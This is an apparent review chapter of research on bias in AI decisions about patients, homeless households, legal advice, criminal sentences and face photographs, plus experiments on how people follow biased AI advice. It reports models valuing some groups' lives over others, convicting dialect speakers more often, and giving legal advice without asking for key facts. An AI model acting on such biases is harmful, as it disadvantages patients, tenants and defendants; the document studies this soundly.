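When only age or drinking differed, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They disagreed more when the two conflicted. In a set of cases that varied age, drinking and general health, the 289 human participants usually put age before drinking but made exceptions, for instance when the younger patient drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

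The models also varied much less than people did. Averaged over 14 cases, 17.3% of people's choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of the models' answers, depending on the model. This matters even if the majority is right. Suppose 80% of doctors would give a kidney to the lighter drinker and 20% to the heavier one. Over 1,000 such decisions by different doctors, about 200 heavier drinkers would get a kidney, but none would if every hospital followed one model that always sides with the majority.

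Offering the models a coin flip hardly helped, because they rarely chose it. Dickerson and colleagues then trained four open models on 3,960 human decisions. When a coin flip was one of the options, training raised the share of people's choices that the best model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted correctly from 45% to 66%. But over 60% of the trained models' coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice. It is also debatable whether a model should copy these choices, since the participants came mainly from rich Western countries and may simply have disapproved of drinkers.

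### Choices where only identity differs

*Inherent Bias in Large Language Models* (Ayoub, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, by having it play physicians who could save only one patient. The patients had similar chances of survival, so there was no medical justification for choosing by race or sex. The researchers ran each of 13 questions 1,000 times. The simulated physicians tended to save patients who resembled them in race, sex, age, politics or sexual orientation. When the prompt did not describe the physician, the model favoured patients who were White, male or young.

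GPT-4's preference for patients similar to the physician it was told to play may only reflect what it had learned about how people expect doctors to behave. The answers it gave when no physician was described are more relevant, because no hospital would tell its software to act as a Republican or a gay physician. In those answers, only the preference for young patients might be justified, because treating them could save more years of life.

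Identity can also change which moral principle a model applies. *Socio-Demographic Bias in Large Language Models Alters Ethical Decision-Making in Healthcare* gave nine models 100 clinical scenarios, each with a yes-or-no choice between two principles, such as respecting a patient's wishes and avoiding harm. Each model answered every scenario ten times without a label and ten times with each of 53 social and demographic labels, for about half a million answers in total. All nine models changed some of their answers. They made the utilitarian choice, which maximises overall benefit, in 6.7% of answers for the label of a Black transgender woman and 17.0% for billionaires.

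These are the two extremes among 53 labels, but the gap between them is much too large to be due to chance. It is harder to say who gains from the gap, because the percentages count principles, not patients who lose out. A utilitarian answer might give a billionaire the treatment in one scenario and deny it in another.

Gender bias may be slightly greater in graver decisions. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Max, on dilemmas about family, work, education and citizenship. Gender cues changed 6.8% of decisions in extreme cases and 6.0% in normal ones, a small but statistically significant difference. None of the dilemmas was medical.

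### Exchange rates between lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how many lives of one kind a model treats as equal to one life of another kind. They showed models two outcomes at a time, asked which "implied state of the world" they would prefer, and accepted only A or B as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders. They then gave each outcome a score, called its utility, so that the difference between two scores predicted how often the model chose one outcome over the other.

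For *N* lives in a given group, the scores closely followed the curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *a* shows how much the model responds to the number of lives and *b* how much it favours the group. If two groups have the same *a*, then *N*₁ lives in the first group have the same utility as *N*₂ in the second when

*N*₁/*N*₂ = e^((*b*₂ − *b*₁)/*a*).

If *a* is 1 and the second group's *b* is higher by 2.3, the exchange rate is 10 to 1. If *a* is 0.5, the same difference in *b* gives a rate of 100 to 1. A model whose choices depend little on numbers can therefore have a very large exchange rate even if its preference between the groups is modest.

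By this method, GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives as equal to one atheist's. It also ranked American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Mazeika and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier.

A pseudonymous blogger, Arctotherium (2025), later ran similar tests on newer models and found that most of them valued the lives of white people and men less than those of others. Only a version of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was roughly egalitarian. Statement's *Are AI models racist?*, a news report on these results, says that GPT-5 traded about twenty white people for one person of another race, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 traded about eight. These results point in the opposite direction to those of Ayoub and colleagues, whose GPT-4 favoured white men. The difference may arise because developers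 changed the models' leanings between 2023 and 2025, or because the tests asked different questions.

The *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar method to 2026 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.3. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, publishes the dashboard and was also behind the original study. The dashboard ranks countries by how strongly a model's answers favor trusting them and welcoming their influence, so the rankings are weak evidence of how the model would prioritize patients from those countries. It also leaves out refusals, so if a model refuses most questions, its ranking is based only on the few it answers.

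### Whether forced choices reveal a preference

The main objection to these tests is that their format can force a model to choose when it has no real preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) had GPT-4o compare lives from 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, the model favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it gave that answer for every pair. Many tests of bias don't offer that option. For example, some of the questions that Ghosh and colleagues used to test medical models asked who should get more care and accepted only "A" or "B".

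Mazeika and colleagues argue that forced choices can still show that a model is indifferent. A model without a preference often picks the option labelled A, whichever outcome it describes, so averaging its answers over both orders gives 50–50. This habit alone therefore cannot produce a consistent exchange rate of 10 to 1. Averaging also made the models' other choices easier to predict. The options' scores predicted some answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, where the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

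*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) offers further support. Adding a neutral option to tests of social stereotypes rarely changed the measured bias by more than five percentage points, because the models' non-neutral answers leaned the same way as before. But these tests did not involve trading lives, and they cannot account for the 100% that Khan and colleagues found.

GPT-4o may have a weak leaning that affects its answer only when it cannot declare a tie, which would fit both sets of results. This might also explain why models rarely flipped a coin to decide who got a kidney. Khan and colleagues' comparisons differed only in nationality, which developers train models to disregard, while the kidney patients differed in age and drinking, which many people consider relevant. If so, a neutral option would protect patients from bias about nationality but not from an overly rigid rule about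 age.

A separate problem is that Mazeika and colleagues asked which state of the world is better, which is different from asking whose life is worth more. News that doctors have cured ten people in a poor country may suggest that the country's health service has improved, so a model could prefer that news even if it values every patient equally.

Exchange rates also depend on what the model is writing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, similar choices both on their own and as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The broad order of the outcomes stayed the same, but the typical exchange rate changed by a factor of 2.47. A change of that size would turn a rate of 10 to 1 into about 4 to 1 or 25 to 1 without reversing the preference, but it could reverse a rate of 1.5 to 1 by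 turning it into 0.6 to 1. Small exchange rates measured with only one kind of prompt are therefore not worth reporting.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* cites research in which individual people also gave unstable answers about kidney allocation. Unstable answers are a poor basis for deciding who gets an organ, although they don't prove that a model or a person has no preference.

### Ranking homeless households

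The most realistic test, in *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), uses assessments of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people from the homelessness services of St. Louis, as well as emergency department records. The researchers showed a model two cases at a time, asked which should have priority, and combined the answers into a ranking. The 698 families alone form about 243,000 pairs, so the team sampled 40% of those pairs.

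A model's choices are inconsistent if it puts family A before B, B before C and C before A. For a long list of families, the standard measure of consistency is about 1 − 4*r*, where *r* is the share of all groups of three that form such a circle. Coin flips would produce circles a quarter of the time and score 0, while a model with circles in 5% of groups would score 0.8. If a model made mistakes only between families with nearly equal needs, the share of circles should fall as the list grows. In the real data it stayed about the same, which suggests that the models also made mistakes in clearer cases.

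Llama's answers contradicted each other least in all four sets of records, but Qwen's rankings changed least when the researchers repeated the whole process. An agency that checked only one of these properties could choose the wrong model. All three models were small and dated from 2024 or early 2025. The researchers ran them on their own equipment because the records were sensitive, and a real agency might have to do the same.

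Pokharel and colleagues did not measure bias between groups, and their consistency score could not detect it, because a model that always put white families first could get a perfect score. Their earlier work, *Street-Level AI* (2025), examined whether models give longer-term housing to the more vulnerable of two households or to the one less likely to become homeless again, with the other household getting an emergency shelter. Housing services face this conflict too, because official policy often gives priority to the most vulnerable while agencies judge their staff by results.

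### How close the tests are to real decisions

None of these experiments tested a system that a hospital or housing agency uses to choose between people. Transplant services rank patients with fixed formulas, and the kidney cases left out medical compatibility, transport and regulation. The tests show what could go wrong if a general-purpose chatbot made the decision, but they are not evidence that patients are now being denied organs or beds because of one.

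Real systems also tend to score people one at a time, which may reduce bias. When Khan and colleagues had models assess job applicants' cover letters, direct comparisons produced more extreme preferences than separate ratings did. But even a small bias in separate scores can matter when care is scarce. Suppose two groups of 100 patients have needs spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a model adds two points to everyone in the first group. If the 20 patients with the highest scores get a bed, the first group gets 11 beds and the second gets 9. If there are only four beds, the first group gets three and the second gets one.

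## Tests of legal advice and legal judgment

A chatbot can give someone worse legal advice without knowing which group they belong to. A tenant in Los Angeles who has just been served with an eviction lawsuit might ask a chatbot in Chinese, her first language, how long she has to respond, without saying where she lives. Under Chinese civil procedure, a defendant has 15 days to file a defence, and the court hears the case even if the defendant files nothing. California gives the tenant ten court days, and if she misses the deadline, her landlord can ask for judgment without a trial. If she was served on a Monday and there are no holidays, her deadline is the Monday two weeks later. If the chatbot gives her the Chinese deadline and she responds on the fifteenth day, she is a day late and may lose her home.

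An answer based on California law can still be bad advice for her. It might help her negotiate a moving date but omit that a landlord's failure to repair the heating can be a defence to a claim for unpaid rent. Or it might mention the defence but suggest asking for $300 off the rent when a lawyer would ask for $3,000. Every sentence in the answer may be true, so she has little chance of noticing the problem. The advice is biased if tenants like her receive it more often than other tenants with the same case.

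### Which country's law the answer assumes

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested how the language of a question affects which country's law the answer describes. They wrote 60 short prompts that did not name a country, each in English and Mandarin Chinese, on topics such as unemployment insurance and protection against discrimination. Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek, answered the prompts under three different instructions. A bilingual reader reviewed all 2,520 answers and recorded which country's rules each one described. The table combines the results for the seven models.

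| Instruction to the model | English prompt, US law assumed | Chinese prompt, Chinese law assumed | Chinese prompt, US law assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 51.0% | 1.0% |
| Answer directly and concisely | 25.2% | 45.2% | 1.4% |
| Give only one answer | 74.5% | 53.3% | 2.4% |

Most of the other answers compared several countries or stayed general. Without an instruction, the models were about twice as likely to choose China for a Chinese prompt as the United States for an English one. All seven models showed the same tendency, whether their developer was a US or a Chinese company.

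The tenant in Los Angeles would therefore have little chance of hearing about US law unless she said where she lived. English speakers outside the US are also at risk. When the models had to give a single answer, three quarters of their answers in English assumed US law, which is wrong for a user in Toronto or Leeds. Wang and Suresh cite a report that Canadian accountants were correcting AI tax advice that applied US rules to their clients.

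Most people who write in Mandarin live in China, which is one reason to assume that a question in Mandarin is about Chinese law. That reason is weaker for ChatGPT or Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not officially offer them in mainland China, so many of the people who use them in Chinese presumably live elsewhere.

The test probably overstates how often real users get the wrong country's law, because its prompts were bare phrases such as "Legal protections against discrimination". A real user might mention dollars, a city or the name of a court. The test covered only two languages and did not measure whether users notice the mistake.

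### Facts that the chatbot never asks for

Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, examined the quality of chatbots' legal advice. They used 65 US court cases about people who had sought legal help from someone without a law licence. For each case, they described the person's situation to 23 chatbots in the first person and asked for help in three successive messages. Software classified 58.4% of the 26,910 answers as legal advice, meaning that they applied the law to the user's situation instead of giving general information. The researchers wrote the prompts to draw out such advice, so the share in ordinary use may be lower.

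Newer models gave legal advice significantly more often than older ones. They also seemed to refer users to a lawyer less often, but that trend could be due to chance (*p* = 0.077). The decline within a conversation was clearer, with 22 of the 23 models recommending a lawyer or legal aid less often in their second answer than in their first. The typical drop was 12.6 percentage points.

Four attorneys reviewed ten conversations each and found that the chatbots often failed to ask for important facts. In a car accident case, for instance, some did not ask about neurological injuries, although one attorney said that clients tend to mention only broken bones or whatever seems most serious to them. Some chatbots also suggested opening demands that were too low, and a claimant who opens at $20,000 is unlikely to end up with $50,000.

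The chatbots also tended to accept the user's view of the problem. When homeowners asked how to stop the forced sale of their house, several models suggested ways to halt it, such as filing for bankruptcy. An attorney objected that the most important step was to understand the owners' finances. Without asking about these, a chatbot could not tell the owners whether a delay was worthwhile. A delay might help only if it gave them time to sell the house themselves for a higher price.

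Escher and colleagues did not compare groups of users, so their audit is not direct evidence of bias. But a chatbot that asks few questions gives better advice to people who already know which facts matter. Someone who has dealt with insurers before may mention the headaches that began after the crash, while a first-time claimant with the same injury may not. Medical chatbots similarly give better answers to users who can supply test results.

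The attorneys reviewed only 40 conversations, and they saw the researchers' labels beside each one, which may have influenced their judgments. The study also did not compare the chatbots with the help people would otherwise have had, and many people would have had none.

### Mothers and fathers in a Czech divorce

*Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026) is the closest legal counterpart to the medical audits. Harašta, Vašina and colleagues wrote a case about a divorcing couple in Brno with two children and similar incomes. They asked four models what percentage of time the children should spend with each parent under Czech law. One version called the parents Adam and Eve, and the other called them Parent1 and Parent2. In each run, one parent had one of nine problems, such as depression, heroin use or violence towards the other parent. The table gives the average share of time the models awarded to the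 parent with the problem.

| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 | Extra gap with names (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4% | 35.4% | 32.8% | 31.8% | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 48.9% | 31.7% | 34.5% | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5% | 33.0% | 27.3% | 30.2% | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7% | 40.7% | 38.5% | 41.6% | 0 |

All four models gave Eve more time than Adam, but this alone does not show bias. Eve had taken parental leave with both children, and so had Parent2. A judge may consider that history relevant, and a model may also infer from it that Parent2 is the mother. The last column therefore shows the gap between Eve and Adam minus the gap between Parent2 and Parent1. For Llama the result is zero, because its apparent preference for mothers is just as large when the parents have no names.

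Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to have by far the strongest bias, but a recording error may have distorted its figures. When the violent partner was Eve, the model apparently gave her a 67.9% share of the time, compared with 30.0% for Parent2. If the program recorded the other parent's share by mistake, Eve's true figure would be 32.1%, close to Parent2's. The same mistake would explain her 60.0% when she controlled the children's social contacts, because her true figure would then be 40.0%, close to Parent2's 38.4%. It might also explain the average of 66.6% for a mother who repeatedly injured her children, where individual answers had a standard deviation of 34 points.

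If the program reversed these three results, names would add only about 5 points for Haiku instead of 15. Harašta and colleagues generally did not keep the full text of successful answers, so their final dataset does not show whether the program reversed the results.

Gemini's result for one problem is harder to dismiss. When a parent had moved the children to Prague without the other's consent, Gemini gave Eve 74.1% and Adam 33.3%, a gap of 41 points. The gap between the unnamed parents was 23 points. The names seem to add about 18 points, but Gemini's answers varied widely on this problem too, and the researchers did not test any of the differences for statistical significance.

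It is also unclear what an unbiased answer would look like. Czech law treats mothers and fathers alike, yet courts gave sole custody to the mother in 64.5% of cases in 2024. A model that favours Eve may be predicting court decisions fairly accurately, but the researchers asked how much time the children *should* spend with each parent. A father who reads that he deserves a third of the time may agree to it without contesting it, adding another case in which the mother got most of the care.

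### Names and the value of a claim

Most earlier tests of advice changed a person's name in the prompt. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) gave GPT-4 and several other models 42 prompts with 40 names, and collected 168,000 answers from GPT-4 alone. None of the prompts asked for legal advice, but some concerned negotiations, such as what to offer first for a used bicycle or car sold by a named person. GPT-4 suggested lower offers to sellers with names common among Black Americans than to those with names common among white Americans, and lower offers to women than to men.

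Including the item's estimated market value in the prompt almost eliminated the differences. Adding more description without a number reduced them less reliably. For a house, the added description created a racial gap, and some of GPT-4's answers included an explicit assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood.

A legal settlement is also a negotiated price. If the same pattern holds for settlements, a claimant who can state her medical bills and lost wages should get a fairer estimate than one who can only ask what her claim is worth. But these figures can also reflect inequality, because lost wages are smaller for someone whose employer underpaid her.

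The names in that study belonged to people the user was dealing with. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied the effect of the user's own name, which ChatGPT had access to in about 15% of its users' chats. They took the first messages of real chats and had six of the company's models answer them under different names for the user. Another model, GPT-4o, then judged whether the differences between two answers reflected a harmful stereotype. For gender, the average rate of such stereotypes was a fraction of 1% in all nine subject areas, including law. Answer quality did not differ significantly by gender or race.

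This is reassuring about insulting or patronising answers, but less so about legal advice, because a settlement figure that is too low contains no stereotype and a grader would have to know the law to notice it. GPT-4o's judgments also matched human raters' judgments less well for race than for gender. Because the messages stayed the same under every name, the method could not detect disadvantages that come from how people write, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge.

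Both studies used models that are now old. Vohra and Ravikiran's newer name test found no significant differences, but it did not cover legal advice, so it is still unclear whether current models value a legal claim differently depending on the claimant's name.

### Dialect and criminal sentences

The best-known test of legal judgment uses dialect and does not mention race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024), Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and King gave language models short texts in African American English and matching texts in standard American English. The texts had nothing to do with any crime. The models had to decide whether to convict or acquit the writer of each text. In a second experiment, the models had to sentence the writer to life in prison or death for murder.

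The models convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the other defendants. They chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the others. At those rates, speakers of African American English would receive about 49 more death sentences per 1,000 murder cases than other defendants facing the same evidence.

Hofmann and colleagues call this prejudice covert. When asked directly about Black people, the newer models mostly gave favourable descriptions, but models shown only the dialect associated its speakers with words such as "lazy" and "stupid". The researchers think training with human feedback taught models to avoid openly racist statements but left the underlying associations in place. People who rate a model's answers can easily spot an insult to Black people but are much less likely to notice that a model gives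 less favourable descriptions of someone who writes "he be working".

The experiment is more important as a warning about tools that summarise witness statements or assess the credibility of asylum seekers, where a person's own words are part of the input. No court sentences people by showing a chatbot a few lines of their writing, and a good model would refuse the question. The models tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) continues research on the distinction behind the study by comparing bias from the way users write with bias from explicit descriptions of them.

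A model can also do harm by rewriting a dialect as standard English, the subject of *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). In African American English, "he be at my door" means he is there regularly. If a chatbot helping a woman apply for a protection order changes this to "he is at my door", her statement no longer describes a pattern of harassment, which she may have to prove.

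### Judging people by their faces

In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed photographs of 1,505 faces to eight models that can interpret images and asked them questions about hiring, health care and law. The legal questions included whether the person posed a security threat and whether they looked more like a criminal or a law-abiding civilian. The right answer to nearly all of the legal questions was "Cannot tell".

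On average, the models answered 60.0% of the legal multiple-choice questions correctly. GPT-5.2 did best, with 86.4%, while Llama 3.2 Vision scored only 7.0%. But the rate of unfavourable answers to the legal questions differed by an average of only 1.8 percentage points between men and women, and by only 2.1 points between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates. A model that identified a suspect in every photograph would score well on a test that measured only such gaps, because it would treat all groups equally.

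A gap that is small in percentage points can still be large in relative terms. In the hiring questions, one Qwen model gave unfavourable answers for 3.5% of men and 0.8% of women, a more than fourfold difference in the opposite direction from what most people would expect. But such ratios can rest on very few answers. In the health questions, another model gave unfavourable answers nine times as often for Black faces as for Asian ones (0.9% against 0.1%). There were 171 Asian faces and six relevant questions, so 0.1% is a single answer. Khazaie and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so readers cannot tell which ratios are reliable.

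### Explanations of the same decision

People who want to appeal against a decision need to know the reasons for it. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) gave five models a decision and asked them only to explain it. The 80 scenarios covered hiring, credit, medical triage and legal risk classification, and each had two versions that differed in who the person was. All eight measures of the explanations, including length, tone and complexity, differed significantly between the two versions.

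That result is weaker than it sounds, because the main test only measured whether the typical absolute gap in length between the two explanations was above zero, regardless of which was longer. Two explanations are almost never exactly the same length, even for people from the same group. If their lengths vary randomly with a standard deviation *s*, the average absolute gap is 2*s*/√π, or about 1.13*s*. A standard deviation of 20 words would therefore produce an average gap of about 23 words without any bias. Veldanda found a gap of 30 words. Comparing two names from the same group would have shown how much of that gap was due to chance.

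The results that show which groups received longer explanations or more reasons are more informative, and they vary by group. Explanations for women were on average 17.3 words longer than those for men and contained more distinct reasons. Explanations for people with Muslim names contained about 1.6 fewer reasons than those for people with Christian names. Explanations for racial minorities and white people did not differ significantly in length. The religious comparison used only eight scenarios, and these figures combine all four subject areas, so they may not hold for law. No human readers rated the explanations, so it is unclear whether the longer ones were more helpful or just repetitive.

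### Why there is less evidence on law than on medicine

There is much more evidence on medical AI than on legal AI. The audits by Omar and colleagues and by Young and Matthews each used a thousand or more cases, while the nearest legal equivalent used one invented divorce with nine variations. Physicians made thousands of judgments in one medical study of wording, while the four attorneys in the audit of legal advice read 40 conversations. The best medical audits also measure a noise floor, but none of the legal tests described here reports one.

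Legal questions often have no agreed right answer. Doctors disagree too, but a blood test or a hospital admission can later show who was right. The nearest equivalent in a legal dispute is a court's decision, and most disputes end before a court makes one. Court decisions, such as those about custody, may also reflect the bias that a researcher wants to measure.

Law also varies from place to place. A severe asthma attack is an emergency in both Brno and Boston, so researchers can reuse a medical vignette almost anywhere. A set of ten questions about eviction would need 500 answers to cover the 50 US states, and local lawyers would have to check each one. The answers go out of date, too. Czech courts gave sole custody to the mother in 86.6% of cases in 2012, but by 2024 that share had fallen by 22 percentage points. Since January 2026, Czech law has no longer distinguished between sole, alternating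 and joint care.

These difficulties apply less to legal questions with a definite answer, such as how many days a tenant has to respond to an eviction lawsuit, than to matters of judgment, such as how much a claim is worth. Researchers could ask an AI system for that deadline in English and in Chinese, name the city in both versions, and count the wrong answers. They could do the same for the correct court, the required form and the right to a fee waiver. A mistake about any of these can lose a case, and the test would need only one lawyer in each place to supply the correct answers.

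## Experiments on how people use the advice

A person who reads a system's advice may correct a biased answer, ignore it or act on it. Guidance on clinical AI consistently calls for human oversight, as Amoei and colleagues point out, but rarely explains how to tell whether the oversight works. One way to tell is to give people the same cases with and without the advice and compare their decisions.

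### Members of the public with a chatbot

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each imagined having one or two of ten medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache. They named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

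The researchers also gave the full text of each case directly to the models. The table shows how often each model succeeded alone and how often it mentioned a relevant condition when a participant described the case.

| Model | Alone, named a relevant condition | Alone, chose the right level of care | With a user, mentioned a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
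| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

The participants' own answers were much worse. In all three chatbot groups, fewer than 34.5% of answers named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% chose the right level of care. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If the chatbot users succeeded a third of the time, the controls succeeded about 47% of the time. The control group and the chatbot users did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care, but with 600 answers per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of five percentage points. All the participants together chose the right level of care in 43.0% of answers, compared with 20% for random guessing.

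Information got lost in both directions. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 users had left out important details in their first message. Only seven of those 16 added symptoms later. Doctors are trained to ask for what a patient leaves out, which is important for diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the final one in 66 cases.

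Users often left the chatbots' suggestions out of their answers. On average, a chatbot named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, roughly twice as often as users did afterwards. It typically suggested about two conditions, and 34.0% of its suggestions were right. Of the conditions users finally listed, 38.7% were right, so users did little better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

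Two users described the headache case to GPT-4o in almost the same way, with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The one who said that the headache had come on suddenly was told to seek emergency care, and the other to rest in a dark room. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). (GPT-4o's answers also vary by chance, so a single pair of conversations cannot prove that the missing word was the cause.)

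The experiment was not designed to measure bias between groups of users. But if one group is less able to pick the right suggestion out of several, its members will benefit less from the same chatbot, no matter how well they describe their symptoms.

Simulated patients are not a good substitute for people. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, and it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real users did. The simulated patient's success rate in each scenario only weakly predicted whether people chose the right level of care, and did not predict whether they named a relevant condition.

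### Trials with other tools and newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the three models are now old. Newer models do better when tested alone, and they may also ask better questions. But the participants in this study didn't benefit from most of the models' knowledge, so a model's score when tested alone is a poor predictor of how much it would help people.

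The design of the tool may matter more than its medical knowledge. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang et al., 2025) compared an LLM with a symptom checker, an app made for assessing symptoms. Participants' accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with a good symptom checker but did not change with the LLM. This may be because users of a symptom checker answer the app's questions, so they do not have to know which facts matter. Not every symptom checker would help, however. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, found that the accuracy of symptom checkers ranged from 11.5% to 90.0%, compared with 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople alone and 57.8% to 76.0% for LLMs alone.

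Researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China have run a much larger trial with a newer model. According to the trial's registration, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 people used either DeepSeek or a search engine between April and July 2025. The results should show whether Bean and colleagues' findings hold for another model and another country.

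In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers offered 5,960 US adults one of three chatbots in the Google Health App. Two guided users in preparing for a doctor's appointment, and the third was an ordinary chatbot with minimal instructions. People who used the guided versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians rated their conversations as more comprehensive. But every participant had a chatbot, so the study did not compare using one with using none. People who feel better prepared also may not make better decisions.

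Users' satisfaction can be a poor guide to quality. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs for medical questions, although they had done no better. In *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between several models' answers to patients' questions, while ten laypeople rated all the models about equally well. The sample is tiny, but if the result holds more widely, patients who get worse answers than others may not know to complain.

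### Biased advice about calling the police

Unlike these trials, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested how people respond to deliberately biased advice. The researchers showed 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to choose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was white or African American, and whether the summary described him as Muslim or did not mention religion.

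One group of participants decided without AI. The others saw advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had trained one version to suggest calling the police more often for African American and Muslim men, and the other to treat all men alike. They also varied the wording. Some advice was prescriptive ("you should call for police help"), and some was descriptive, only flagging a call for risk of violence.

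The table shows how the man's identity affected the odds that participants called the police. A value above 1 means more calls to the police for African American or Muslim men.

| Participants and comparison | No AI | Prescriptive, unbiased | Prescriptive, biased | Descriptive, unbiased | Descriptive, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African American vs white | 0.84 | 0.72 | 1.54 | 0.99 | 1.12 |
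| Clinicians, Muslim vs not mentioned | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.49 | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Others, African American vs white | 1.10 | 0.89 | 1.55 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Others, Muslim vs not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.07 | 1.72 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Only the four odds ratios for biased prescriptive advice differ significantly from 1. If clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they did so for about 40% of African American men. The racial bias influenced clinicians about as much as everyone else, so their training did not protect them. People who had shown no bias of their own made biased decisions because they followed the model's advice.

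The descriptive flags seem to have done no harm mainly because people ignored them, which also means they couldn't improve decisions. A biased prescriptive recommendation to call the police multiplied the odds of a call by 2.82 among clinicians and 3.82 among non-clinicians, while a biased flag had no detectable effect on either group. Clinicians did respond somewhat to the unbiased flags (odds ratio 1.57). Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have ignored the biased flags because the biased model flagged so many calls that they stopped trusting it.

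The evidence that flags prevent bias is also weaker for race than for religion. For clinicians, the racial odds ratio was 1.54 with prescriptive advice and 1.12 with flags, but both estimates are so uncertain that the difference could easily be due to chance. The difference for Muslim men is harder to attribute to chance, especially among the non-clinicians.

*Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on decision support, argues that even a system that only describes a situation can favour some goals and values over others. Someone has to choose which risks the software flags and how high a risk must be before it is flagged. If a system flagged violence but never the danger that an encounter with the police poses to the patient, it would push people towards one decision without recommending it.

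The experiment may have missed bias that participants already had. The summaries stated race and religion, which may have made participants guard against bias. One summary said the man had taken no drugs or alcohol because he was a practising Muslim, which could also have made him seem less dangerous.

### Explanations and citations

If people follow biased advice because they can't see how the model reached it, an explanation might help. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw some cases without AI, some with a reasonably accurate model and some with one that the researchers had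 deliberately biased. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which highlights the parts of the chest X-ray that the model relied on.

| Advice | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
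|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians without AI were right 73.0% of the time. Heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the percentage points of accuracy lost to the biased model, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, and clinicians still followed the model. However, each clinician saw only three biased predictions, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. A doctor who used the same tool for months might learn to distrust its advice about older patients.

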